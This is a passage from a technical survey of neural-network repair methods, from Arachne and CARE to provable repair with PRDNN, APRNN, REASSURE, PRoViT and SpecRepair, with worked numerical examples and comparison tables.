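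Arachne's choice of weights was fairly stable. Sohn and colleagues ran it 30 times on CIFAR-10, each time with five images of cats that the network had labelled as dogs. The runs selected 86 different weights in total, compared with about 163 if none had overlapped. When the five failures were of mixed kinds, the runs selected 145 different weights out of a possible 168. The stability in the cat and dog runs suggests that the scores reflect something specific to that confusion, but it doesn't prove that these weights cause it.

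Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, the revised version of the paper, extended the method to all layers. The forward impact became

$$\frac{o_i w_{i,j}}{\sum_l o_l w_{l,j}} \cdot \frac{\partial O}{\partial o_j}$$

where $j$ can now be any neuron and $O$ is the network's final output. The fraction is the weight's share of everything that flows into neuron $j$, and the derivative is that neuron's influence on the output. The revised version also computes both scores on an equal number of correctly handled inputs. It divides each score on the failing inputs by one plus the same score on the correct inputs, which favours weights that matter mainly to the failure.

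### A worked example

Suppose a network has two neurons in its last hidden layer and two labels, A and B. For one input the hidden activations are (2, 0.5). The weights to A are (1.0, 0.4) and the weights to B are (0.8, 0.6), so A scores $2 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 2.2$ and B scores $2 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.9$. The network predicts A, but the correct label is B.

Computing the gradient loss requires converting the scores to probabilities. Softmax gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.3}) \approx 0.574$ and B 0.426. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is 0.574 times the neuron's activation for a weight to A and $-0.574$ times the activation for a weight to B.

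| Weight | Value | Gradient loss | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron to A | 1.0 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| Second neuron to A | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| First neuron to B | 0.8 | −1.15 | 1.6 |
| Second neuron to B | 0.6 | −0.29 | 0.3 |

The gradient's sign shows which way to move a weight, and its size shows how much the move would matter. The weight from the first neuron to A ties for the largest gradient and has the largest forward impact, so it is the only weight on the Pareto front.

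Lowering this weight by 0.2 fixes the error, because A now scores 1.8 and B scores 1.9. But the change also affects other inputs that activate the first neuron. For example, an input with activations (3, 0.5) that belongs to A used to score 3.2 for A and 2.7 for B. It now scores 2.6 for A and 2.7 for B, so the network misclassifies it. In fact, the network now chooses B for every input that activates the second neuron, because both weights from the first neuron are 0.8 and it adds the same amount to each score.

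A smaller edit avoids this. Any weight between about 0.834 and 0.849 gives both inputs the right label. At 0.84, B leads by 1.90 to 1.88 on the failing input, and A leads by 2.72 to 2.70 on the other. A method can find this narrow range only if it checks the correctly classified input as well as the failing one. Even then, the edit can cause errors on inputs outside the repair set. For example, an input of class A with activations (1, 0.5) was classified correctly before the edit, by 1.2 to 1.1, but is misclassified at 0.84, by 1.04 to 1.10.

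An edit affects every input that activates the neuron, so changing a few weights can change many outputs. In the CIFAR-10 runs on cats and dogs, Sohn and colleagues changed about five of the roughly 41,000 weights in the final layer. On 10,000 test images, this corrected 106 wrong answers and made 98 correct ones wrong. In a small classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, changing about five weights corrected 67 answers and made 89 correct ones wrong.

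Changing even one weight can alter a network's predictions. For the revised version of their paper, Sohn and colleagues picked single weights with above-average gradients and added random noise to them until the predictions for at least 0.1% of test inputs switched between right and wrong. On average, 0.17% of predictions switched on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 4.94%, or more than 600 images, on a traffic-sign classifier.

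### How Arachne searches for new values

Arachne tries many candidate patches and scores each one by running the patched network. The score depends partly on the number of right and wrong answers. Gradient descent can lower the loss on a failing input, but it can't optimize this number directly because the number has no useful gradient.

The first version used *particle swarm optimisation*. It keeps 100 candidates, called particles, and treats each as a point with one coordinate per chosen weight. It draws their starting positions at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in the final layer. In each round, every particle moves according to

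$$v \leftarrow \chi\left(v + u_1(p - x) + u_2(g - x)\right), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

where $x$ is the particle's position and $v$ its velocity. The best position this particle has found so far is $p$, and the best that any particle has found is $g$. The random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ vary the pull towards each, and the constant $\chi$ keeps the particles from flying apart. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten without improvement.

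A *fitness function* decides which positions are best. In the first version it was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{fixed}}}{1 + L_{\text{neg}}} + \frac{1 + n_{\text{kept}}}{1 + L_{\text{pos}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of inputs in the failing set $I_{\text{neg}}$ that the patch corrects, and $L_{\text{neg}}$ is the loss on that set. $I_{\text{pos}}$ is a sample of 200 inputs that the network classified correctly before the patch, $n_{\text{kept}}$ is the number it still classifies correctly, and $L_{\text{pos}}$ is the loss on that sample. The loss terms guide the search when a patch lowers the loss without yet changing any predicted label.

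When there is only one failing input, this formula gives much more weight to the correct inputs. Correcting the failing input adds less than 2 points to the score. If the losses are averaged per input, as is usual, a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 on the correct inputs lowers the score by about 1.6 points, even if every answer stays right. The search may therefore reject a patch that fixes the failure without causing any new errors.

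The revised version replaced the swarm with *differential evolution*. To propose a new candidate, this algorithm picks three existing ones, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and combines them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_1 + F\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

The factor $F$ varies randomly between 0.5 and 1. Only some coordinates take the new value, and the rest keep the current candidate's value. The new candidate replaces the current one if its fitness is at least as high. Steps shrink as the candidates converge, because step size depends on the distance between existing candidates.

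The fitness function changed as well. Each input now scores 1 if the network gets it right and $1/(L+1)$ if not, so the search gains nothing by making the network more confident about answers that are already correct. The total is

$$\text{fitness} = \sum_{x \in I_{\text{pos}}} \text{score}(x) + \alpha \sum_{x \in I_{\text{neg}}} \text{score}(x)$$

The constant $\alpha$, normally 10, sets how much a failing input counts relative to a correct one. When Sohn and colleagues repaired the confusion of cats with dogs at $\alpha = 10$, accuracy on held-out images rose by 40 percentage points for cats and fell by 37 for dogs. At $\alpha = 1$, it rose by only 5.7 points for cats and fell by 3.8 for dogs.

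These numbers suggest that the network mostly became more likely to answer "cat" and no better at telling cats from dogs. Sohn and colleagues had similarly described the first version as shifting the network's priorities without teaching it anything new. They recommended it as a temporary fix until developers can retrain the network properly.

### Testing whether the choice of weights matters

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne's localisation by comparing the weights it selects with weights chosen at random or by gradient loss alone. They used three image classifiers, deliberately undertrained to keep training accuracy below 90%. Each attempt targeted one misclassified training image and succeeded if it corrected that image without causing any of the 200 correctly classified ones to be misclassified. In 30 attempts per network, full localisation succeeded in 20% on Fashion-MNIST, 37% on CIFAR-10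 and 63% on traffic signs. Changing randomly chosen weights never corrected the image. Gradient loss alone succeeded in 20% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 27% on traffic signs.

Sohn and colleagues concluded that localisation is necessary, but the comparison was uneven. By their description, the two baselines selected as many weights as there were failing inputs, which was one in this test, while the Pareto front could contain several. One random weight among the roughly 176,000 in the traffic-sign network's final layer had almost no chance of helping.

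In the revised version, Sohn and colleagues gave each baseline about as many weights as Arachne selected, between 8 and 14 depending on the network. They also used fully trained networks and tried to repair more errors at once, a random tenth of all test errors. The table gives the repair rate on those errors, followed by the break rate on all the test images the network had classified correctly.

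| Network | Arachne's scores | Gradient loss only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% / 3.1% | 13.6% / 5.9% | 1.7% / 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.8% | 5.4% / 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% / 0.7% | 10.7% / 0.8% | 0.9% / 0.0% |

Changing random weights now repaired some errors, and on Fashion-MNIST it did more than half as well as changing the located ones. Arachne's scores still helped clearly on the other two networks. On CIFAR-10, their main benefit over gradient loss alone was that the repair broke fewer correct answers. No choice of weights improved overall accuracy much. With Arachne's scores, the number of correct test answers fell by 14 and 17 on the first two networks and rose by 8 on traffic signs. Arachne is designed to fix one confusion at a time, so a random mix of errors is hard for it to repair.

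The experiment with single noisy weights allowed a more direct check, because Sohn and colleagues knew which weight they had altered. On Fashion-MNIST, Arachne ranked the altered weight above 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.4% for gradient loss alone. The scores narrow the search a great deal, but they don't necessarily identify the altered weight. The network has about 79,000 weights, so if the ranking covered them all, more than 400 unaltered weights ranked higher on average, and Arachne changes only about eight.

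### Finding faults by intervention: CARE

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced CARE, which ranks whole neurons by what happens when it takes control of them. The developer first defines a number $y$ that measures the misbehaviour. For unfairness, $y$ could be the difference between a network's outputs for two people who differ only in gender. CARE then computes

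$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \mid do(x = \beta)\,\right]$$

The notation $do(x=\beta)$ means that CARE fixes the output of neuron $x$ at the value $\beta$, whatever the input. With the neuron fixed, CARE runs a large sample of inputs through the network and averages the misbehaviour. It then selects the neurons whose fixed values affect this average most as candidates for repair, up to 10% of all neurons.

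Sun and colleagues overstate the difference between gradients and CARE's measure when they argue that gradients capture only correlation while the measure captures causes. A gradient also describes the effect of changing a neuron, but only for a very small change. CARE can detect effects that appear when a neuron moves far from its current value.

Particle swarm optimisation then adjusts the weights of the selected neurons, starting from their existing values. It minimises

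$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

where $U$ is the rate of misbehaviour, so here a higher $\alpha$ protects accuracy. In one example, a network with 139 neurons predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The chance of a favourable prediction differed by 1.3 percentage points between women and men. CARE adjusted 13 neurons and reduced the gap to 0.7 points, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the developer values such a small gap.

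Sun and colleagues also replaced CARE's localisation with three alternatives and kept the same search. Their tests covered six fairness repairs on small networks, three image classifiers with *backdoors*, and three small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through corrupted training data, that makes the network give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Averaging their results by task gives the share of the misbehaviour that each version removed:

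| Neurons open to change | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 61.9% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Largest gradients | 73.6% | 17.8 points | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Random | 73.7% | 11.8 points | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| All | 67.8% | 20.1 points | 36.2% | 74.2% |

This is better evidence for localisation than Arachne's first test, because the gradient and random versions changed the same number of neurons as CARE. Backdoor repair worked only when the right neurons were chosen. For unfairness, changing random neurons removed slightly more of the problem, but localisation better preserved accuracy. The comparison favoured CARE somewhat, since every version used the value of $\alpha$ that Sun and colleagues had set for CARE.

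The last row is weak evidence about network-level repair, because Sun and colleagues gave the search over all neurons only as much time as CARE had used, and it did not converge. Swarm search works poorly with many weights, whereas gradient descent routinely trains millions.

In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) write that CARE's main limitations are its loss of accuracy and the heavy computation its search requires. They describe a 2024 successor, CCBR, which traces what a network would have done if a neuron had behaved differently. CCBR's search is designed to balance several goals, but it also reduced accuracy in some cases, and Vares and Johnson are unsure whether it can be used on larger networks.

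### Finding faults in the training history: NeuRecover

Arachne's first version scored weights only on failing inputs, so it could easily select a weight that many correct answers depended on. The revised version addressed this by comparing failing inputs with correct ones. *NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) instead examined how the network had changed during training.

NeuRecover compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training, one epoch before the end in the published experiments. Inputs that the earlier copy got right and the finished network gets wrong are *regressed*, and those that went from wrong to right are *improved*. Tokui and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that an error is easier to correct if the network once handled the input properly.

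NeuRecover computes the gradient loss and forward impact of each weight on both groups, and also measures how much each weight changed between the two copies. It takes the highest-ranking weights on each measure and combines the resulting sets:

$$W_{\text{localised}} = (R \cap C) \setminus M$$

$R$ contains the weights that rank highly on both scores for the regressed inputs, $M$ contains those that rank highly on both for the improved inputs, and $C$ contains the weights that changed most. The selected weights are therefore those that changed a lot and strongly affect the regressed inputs but not the improved ones. Particle swarm optimisation then finds new values for them, as in Arachne.

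The rule protects recent gains, but it requires a saved copy from training, which someone who downloads a finished network may not have. NeuRecover also applies only to fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and not to the convolutional layers that detect local patterns in images.

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) uses Arachne's two scores, forward impact and gradient loss, to find weights that contribute to a different kind of failure, the unequal treatment of groups such as women and men. Tests on image and tabular classifiers showed that it helps to consider fairness both when choosing the weights and when changing them.

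### Activation patterns, probes and Shapley values

A much older idea from software debugging is *spectrum-based* fault localisation. A line of code is suspicious if it runs in many failing tests and few passing ones. For networks, an active neuron takes the place of a line that runs. One common formula for suspicion is

$$s = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{F\,(a_f + a_p)}}$$

where $F$ is the number of failing inputs, and $a_f$ and $a_p$ are the numbers of failing and correct inputs that activate the neuron. Suppose there are 10 failing and 1,000 correct inputs. A neuron that is active on 8 of the failures and 10 of the correct inputs scores 0.60. A neuron that is active on every input scores only 0.10, although it is involved in every failure.

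Neurons rarely act alone, so Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) apply this idea to pathways of neurons through the layers. They first work backwards from the output to find the neurons that contributed most to it. However, a neuron may be active during failures without causing them.

*Mutation* avoids this problem by altering parts of the network and observing the effect. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) cites GenMuNN as a mutation-based method for repairing networks. Mutation can require a lot of computation, because each altered copy has to process the test inputs again.

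INNER, presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2024, locates faults with *probes*, which are simple models that predict something from the activity inside a network. It uses them to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then follows the important neurons through the network and optimises them.

SHARPEN, which *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* introduced in 2026, uses *Shapley values*. These come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ achieves without the others, the share of member $j$ in a team $N$ of $n$ members is

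$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This is how much $j$ adds on average when the members join in a random order. Here the members are neurons, and the winnings are the score of a chosen label. Considering every group of neurons is impossible in practice, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. It compares each neuron's activation with a reference level and traces the contributions backwards through the network in a single pass.

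To find a backdoor, SHARPEN computes these values for the same input in the faulty network and in a clean copy. It ranks the layers by the average difference between the two networks, then ranks the neurons within the most suspicious layers. In a convolutional layer, it can also pick out individual weights. For example, a weight of 0.73 that multiplies an input of 1.62 contributes about 1.18 to the neuron's total, which may make the weight a candidate for repair.

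The need for a clean copy is a serious restriction, because a developer who still has the network from before the attack could often go back to using it. Comparing the two networks is more useful when the newer one has also learned something the developer wants to keep.

### Other ways to set the new values

SHARPEN's search, *CMA-ES*, improves on a swarm by learning which weights should change together. It draws candidate changes from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the candidates that did well. If raising one weight helps only when another falls, the distribution becomes elongated in that direction. Each candidate change $\delta$ receives a penalty with four parts:

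$$D(\delta) = w_1 \frac{L_{\text{pro}}}{L_{\text{pro}}^{0}} + w_2 L_{\text{acc}} + w_3 \frac{L_{\text{act}}}{L_{\text{act}}^{0}} + w_4 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The four terms measure the remaining misbehaviour, the accuracy lost, the distance between the network's internal activity and its activity on normal inputs, and the size of the change. The superscript 0 marks values before the repair, and the constants $w_1$ to $w_4$ set the relative importance of the terms. The last term discourages large changes, but as the worked example showed, a small change can still affect many inputs.

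Search can be slow because every candidate requires many runs of the network. On VGG16, a fairly large image classifier, CARE took nearly 11 hours (more than 39,000 seconds) to remove a backdoor, while SHARPEN took about three minutes. SHARPEN's developers ran this comparison. The two methods differ in both localisation and search, so CMA-ES may not account for all of the speedup.

Gradient descent offers a cheaper alternative when the goal has a usable gradient. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* describes I-REPAIR as finding influential neurons and correcting them by gradient descent. In general, a method of this kind updates the weights by

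$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

This is the same step as in fine-tuning, except for $m$, a list with 1 for each selected weight and 0 for every other weight. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so $m \odot g$ sets the gradient $g$ to 0 for the unselected weights, and they do not change.

In the worked example, suppose gradient descent adjusts only the weight from the first neuron to A and stops as soon as the network gets the failing input right. With a learning rate of 0.1, it stops after two steps with the weight at 0.78, and the network then gets the previously correct input, with activations (3, 0.5), wrong. With a rate of 0.03, it stops after five steps with the weight at 0.838, and both inputs are right. The method did not use the correct input, so it landed in the safe range by luck, but smaller steps made this more likely. Learning rate matters for the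 same reason when every weight can change.

Other methods calculate the new weights directly, using a constraint solver or, in some language-model editors, a formula for a rank-one change to a weight matrix.

IDNN freezes the outputs of suspect neurons, so it needs no new weight values. Freezing a neuron at zero switches it off. The approach suits a neuron that does little except cause the failure, as may happen with a backdoor. If the neuron also contributes to correct outputs, freezing it destroys useful information. In the worked example, the inputs (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) differ only in the first neuron. Freezing that neuron at any value makes the network produce the same output for both inputs, so one of the two answers must be wrong.

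## What can be proved about a repair

If a search or fine-tuning run fails, a repair may still exist. *Provable repair* methods write the required outputs as constraints on the weights and pass them to a solver. If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network meets every requirement. Some of these methods also find the smallest change, or prove that no repair exists.

In the worked example from the previous section, let $w$ be the weight from the first neuron to label A. The failing input, with activations (2, 0.5), requires $2w + 0.2 < 1.9$, and the input with activations (3, 0.5) requires $3w + 0.2 > 2.7$. Both hold when $w$ is between about 0.833 and 0.85. The third input, with activations (1, 0.5), requires $w > 0.9$, so no value of $w$ works for all three.

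Changing the other last-layer weights would not help. A's lead over B is a linear function of the activations, and (2, 0.5) lies midway between (1, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), so if A leads at both of those points, it must also lead at the midpoint. A repair that gets all three inputs right has to change an earlier layer, which is much harder.

### How PRDNN makes an earlier layer solvable

A weight that feeds a ReLU neuron affects both which inputs activate the neuron and how large its output is when it is active. Because neurons can switch on or off as the weights change, the constraints are no longer linear. Repairing even one layer exactly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

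PRDNN, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, makes two copies of the network, which together form a *decoupled network*. The *activation channel* keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The *value channel* computes the outputs, and the repair changes only this copy. Before the repair, the decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a network that has one input $x$ and three hidden neurons. For $x$ between 0 and 2, only two of the neurons matter, and the output is

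$$N(x) = -\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The network gives −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. Suppose the output must instead lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first point, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the changes to the weights from $x$ to the two neurons, and $\Delta_4$ the change to the second neuron's constant term, which is −1. Since the activation channel fixes which neurons are active, the repaired outputs are

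$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

Both are linear in the changes, so finding the smallest repair is a *linear program*, a problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. If size means the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest repair is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.133$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, each at the edge of its permitted range.

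The same weights would fail in an ordinary network. The second neuron would compute $\text{ReLU}(2.133x - 1)$, which is already active at $x = 0.5$ and would add 0.067 to the output there. The output would then be −0.733, outside the range. In the decoupled network, the activation channel keeps this neuron off until $x$ reaches 1.

For a network of any size, the program is

$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\left(N(x) + J_x \Delta\right) \le b_x \;\text{ for every listed input } x$$

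The matrix $J_x$ describes how each output responds to each weight in the chosen layer. $A_x$ and $b_x$ express the requirement, for example that "fox squirrel" must score higher than every other label. Solvers handle such programs in polynomial time. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel can meet the requirements. A failed fine-tuning run cannot prove that no such change exists, because a different learning rate might have succeeded.

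A disadvantage of decoupling is that it can make the output jump. In the repaired example, the output falls to −1.6 as $x$ approaches 1 from below, then jumps to about −0.47. Majd, Clark and colleagues consider PRDNN unusable for robot control because of such jumps (*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, 2023).

### From listed inputs to whole regions

PRDNN can also guarantee the output for infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into *linear regions*. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the output is a linear function of the input. Changing the value channel does not move the boundaries of these regions. A linear function that stays within its limits at every corner of a region stays within them throughout the region, so the solver only has to check the corners.

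Suppose the output in the example must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. A region boundary at $x = 1$ splits this interval in two, so the program needs constraints at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with $x = 1$ checked from both sides. The smallest repair is $\Delta_2 = -0.2$, with no other changes. It gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at the three points, and the output is linear between neighbouring points.

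This form of the guarantee requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The number of linear regions can also grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so in practice PRDNN covers only lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space. A slice through the space of images contains infinitely many images, but a camera would produce almost none of them.

### Repairing the network without changing its structure

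Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) avoid the second channel in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, APRNN, adds constraints that keep each neuron on or off, as it was at a chosen reference input. It can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones.

In the running example, this means the second neuron must stay off at $x = 0.5$. If only the same three numbers may change, the smallest repair becomes $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 = 1.2$ and $\Delta_4 = -0.1$. The total change rises from 1.73 to 1.9, but the result is an ordinary network whose output has no jumps.

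APRNN repairs a region by first making the network linear across the whole region, then correcting its outputs at the corners. It therefore doesn't need to list the original linear regions and can handle more than two dimensions. But the added constraints may exclude valid repairs, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network has five inputs and 13,350 weights. They divided its valid input space into 27,600 pieces and, in 102 seconds, produced a network that satisfies five safety properties everywhere in that space, including on unseen inputs. The proof does not cover the quality of the advice in other respects.

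A solver's guarantee covers only the constraints it is given. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) first locates suspicious weights and then solves for small changes to them. When it repairs a hidden layer, it constrains which neurons are active, because constraining the final output would require too many constraints. In one small example, every correctly classified input of class 0 switched one neuron off and another on. Changing a single weight from −1.5 to −1.9 gave the failing input the same pattern, and the network then labelled it correctly.

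The solver guarantees the pattern, but Usman and colleagues observed the connection between pattern and label only in examples. NNrepair also solves for each label separately and combines the resulting networks. It raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on data with planted backdoor patterns and by up to 10.40 points on images altered to fool the network. It raised overall accuracy on ordinary data by only 0.20 points.

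### Adding a patch for one region

REASSURE, which Fu and Li introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), keeps the existing weights unchanged and adds a small *patch network* for the linear region that contains the failing input. Inside the region, the output becomes $N(x) + p(x)$, where $p$ is a linear correction. A second added network makes the correction fade out smoothly beyond the region's boundary.

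The guarantee covers the whole linear region, including unlisted inputs. But Tao and colleagues point out that REASSURE can return an incorrect network without reporting a problem if two listed inputs in the same region have conflicting requirements.

Each patch is also large. Repairing one region of a digit classifier with 89,610 weights adds 164,851 more. In another of Tao and colleagues' tests, repairing 500 regions increased a network from 150,210 weights to 318 million, and the repaired network took a minute to classify one image.

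### Repairing only the last layer of a vision Transformer

Vision Transformers contain many operations that PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE cannot handle, but their last layer is linear. PRoViT, the method Nawas, Tao and Thakur present in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, therefore repairs only that layer. The standard linear program for this has a variable for every last-layer weight, whereas PRoViT's has variables only for the weights of labels that occur in the repair set. If the set contains 4 of 1,000 labels, the program has 250 times fewer variables. For each image in the set, the constraints require the correct label's score to exceed the scores of the set's other labels and the highest score that the original network gave to any label.

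On the Transformer ViT-B/16, repairing 700 images took 261 seconds with this program and 28,115 seconds with the standard one. With larger repair sets, the standard program ran out of memory, while PRoViT repaired 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds.

PRoViT's guarantee covers only the listed images. A developer can check such a guarantee for any network by running the images through it, so PRoViT's fine-tuning variant gives the same assurance if it finishes. Nawas and colleagues applied this variant to the last layer and compared it with the linear program, with a combination of the two, and with fine-tuning of all layers. In one test on ViT-L/32, the repair set contained 2,000 weather-corrupted images from four labels:

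| Method | Accuracy lost on ordinary images | Accuracy gained on other corrupted images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.01 points | 43.8 points | 440 s |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.22 points | 53.4 points | 537 s |
| One fine-tuning pass, then linear program | 0.08 points | 49.1 points | 541 s |
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 76.8 points | 24.7 points | 8,502 s |

Last-layer fine-tuning generalised best and did little damage. After fine-tuning of all layers, the network classified only about 0.2% of ordinary images correctly. This is a poor test of network-level repair as developers would practise it, because the repair set contained only four labels and, without replay, nothing in the training helped preserve accuracy on the other 996.

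Last-layer repair was much less successful on convolutional networks. On ResNet152, the linear program reduced ordinary accuracy by 11.3 points and last-layer fine-tuning reduced it by 77.9. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work.

### Small changes in weights and small changes in behaviour

PRDNN guarantees the smallest possible change to one layer's weights, but it does not limit how many of the network's outputs change. In the running example, the smallest repair for the two listed points alters the output for every $x$ with $0 < x \le 2$. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired different layers of SqueezeNet, each repair was the smallest possible for its layer, but repairs to early layers could reduce accuracy far more than repairs to later ones.

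For this reason, Majd and colleagues minimised both the original training loss and the size of the change when they repaired a network that controls a prosthetic ankle. Their method enforces the safety limits as hard constraints, but only on the sampled inputs.

A lookup table that stores the right answers for the listed inputs and leaves the network untouched makes the smallest possible change in behaviour. Tao and colleagues included one in a comparison on three digit classifiers, using 100 foggy digits as the repair set. Both the table and REASSURE lost no accuracy on clean digits and gained none on foggy digits outside the repair set. APRNN gained 19 to 32 percentage points on those other foggy digits and lost 1.3 to 2.7 points on clean ones. PRDNN gained 7 to 23 points and lost 2 to 10.

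A repair can generalise only if it changes the network's answers on failures that nobody listed. Strict locality, like that of REASSURE, prevents nearly all such changes. Minimising the change in weights permits them but does not guarantee that they will be improvements. Developers therefore have to test provable repairs on unlisted inputs, just as they would any other repair.

### PRDNN against fine-tuning

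Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with two baselines. One fine-tuned all weights until the network was correct on every input in the repair set. The other fine-tuned a single layer, penalised large changes and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. All methods received the same repair set, which included some inputs that the network already handled correctly. For repairs of lines and slices, the baselines received randomly sampled points from the same lines or slices, as many as PRDNN received.

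The first task used 752 hard-to-classify photographs and a version of SqueezeNet restricted to nine labels. The second used 100 lines, each running from a clean image of a digit to a foggy version of it, and a digit classifier with 88,010 weights. Accuracy lost is the fall in overall accuracy on ordinary inputs, not the break rate.

| Task and method | Repair set correct | Accuracy lost | Accuracy gained on similar failures | Time |
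|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographs:** PRDNN, best layer | 100% | 5.3 points | Not tested | 8 min |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 13.4–15.4 points | Not tested | 82–153 min |
| Fine-tuning, best single layer | 18–19% | None | Not tested | 2–3 min |
| **Digits:** PRDNN, layer 2 | 100%, whole lines | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 min |
| PRDNN, layer 3 | 100%, whole lines | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 s |
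| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 100% of sampled points | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 100% of sampled points | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 2 s |
| Fine-tuning, single layer | 63–70% of sampled points | 0.05–0.6 points | 0.5–12.9 points | 2–5 s |

On the photographs, PRDNN lost less than half as much accuracy as full fine-tuning. This result is somewhat optimistic, because Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best of ten layers using the same 500 or so images they used to measure the loss. The reported time covers only that layer, and trying all ten in sequence took over four hours. PRDNN found a repair in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. Single-layer fine-tuning did no damage, but it corrected almost no photographs beyond the 18.6% the network already got right.

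The digit results are less favourable to PRDNN. At the lower learning rate, fine-tuning generalised better than either provable repair and lost less accuracy than the repair of layer 3. Sotoudeh and Thakur rightly stress that fine-tuning is sensitive to such settings. At the higher rate it lost ten times as much accuracy, and one run with 50 lines fell to near-chance performance and never recovered. PRDNN did better when data was scarce. With 10 lines, its repair of layer 2 lost 1.3 points of accuracy and gained 30.7 points in generalisation, while fine-tuning at the lower rate lost 8.3 and gained 27.5.

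The third task was to repair ten two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network's input space. PRDNN succeeded in 21 seconds, broke none of 5,466 correctly handled test points and corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar failures. Full fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the failures, 5,250, but broke 650 correct points. Its errors on its own training sample rose from 3 to 181 before Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped it after 78 minutes. Fine-tuning either of the last two layers alone corrected all 5,466 similar failures and broke less than 1% of the correct points, but left errors in the training sample. PRDNN could repair only the last layer, and proved that no repair of any other layer would meet the constraints.

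### Guarantees for retrained networks

Network-level repair can also come with a proof. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) retrains the whole network and then uses a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement throughout a region of inputs.

SpecRepair starts by searching for counterexamples. It defines a score $s(x)$ that is negative whenever the output for $x$ violates the requirement, and uses an optimiser to find inputs with the lowest scores. It then continues training on the original data with an added penalty for each counterexample $x_i$:

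$$L(w) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\left(0,\, -s(x_i)\right)$$

If a counterexample remains after training, SpecRepair doubles that counterexample's penalty weight $\mu_i$ and trains again. It then searches for new counterexamples and repeats the process. Once the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, the verifier checks the whole region. The optimiser does most of the searching because it is faster, but it can miss violations, so the guarantee depends on the verifier's final check.

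Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on a digit classifier. In each of 100 cases, the network had to give the right label to every image whose pixels all lay within 0.03 of those in one particular image. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100, with a median accuracy of 96.0% after repair, compared with 97.8% before. Each proof covers the neighbourhood of a single image. Repairing ten such neighbourhoods at once succeeded in all ten attempts but lowered median accuracy to 93.1%. With 25 at once, three of four attempts succeeded.

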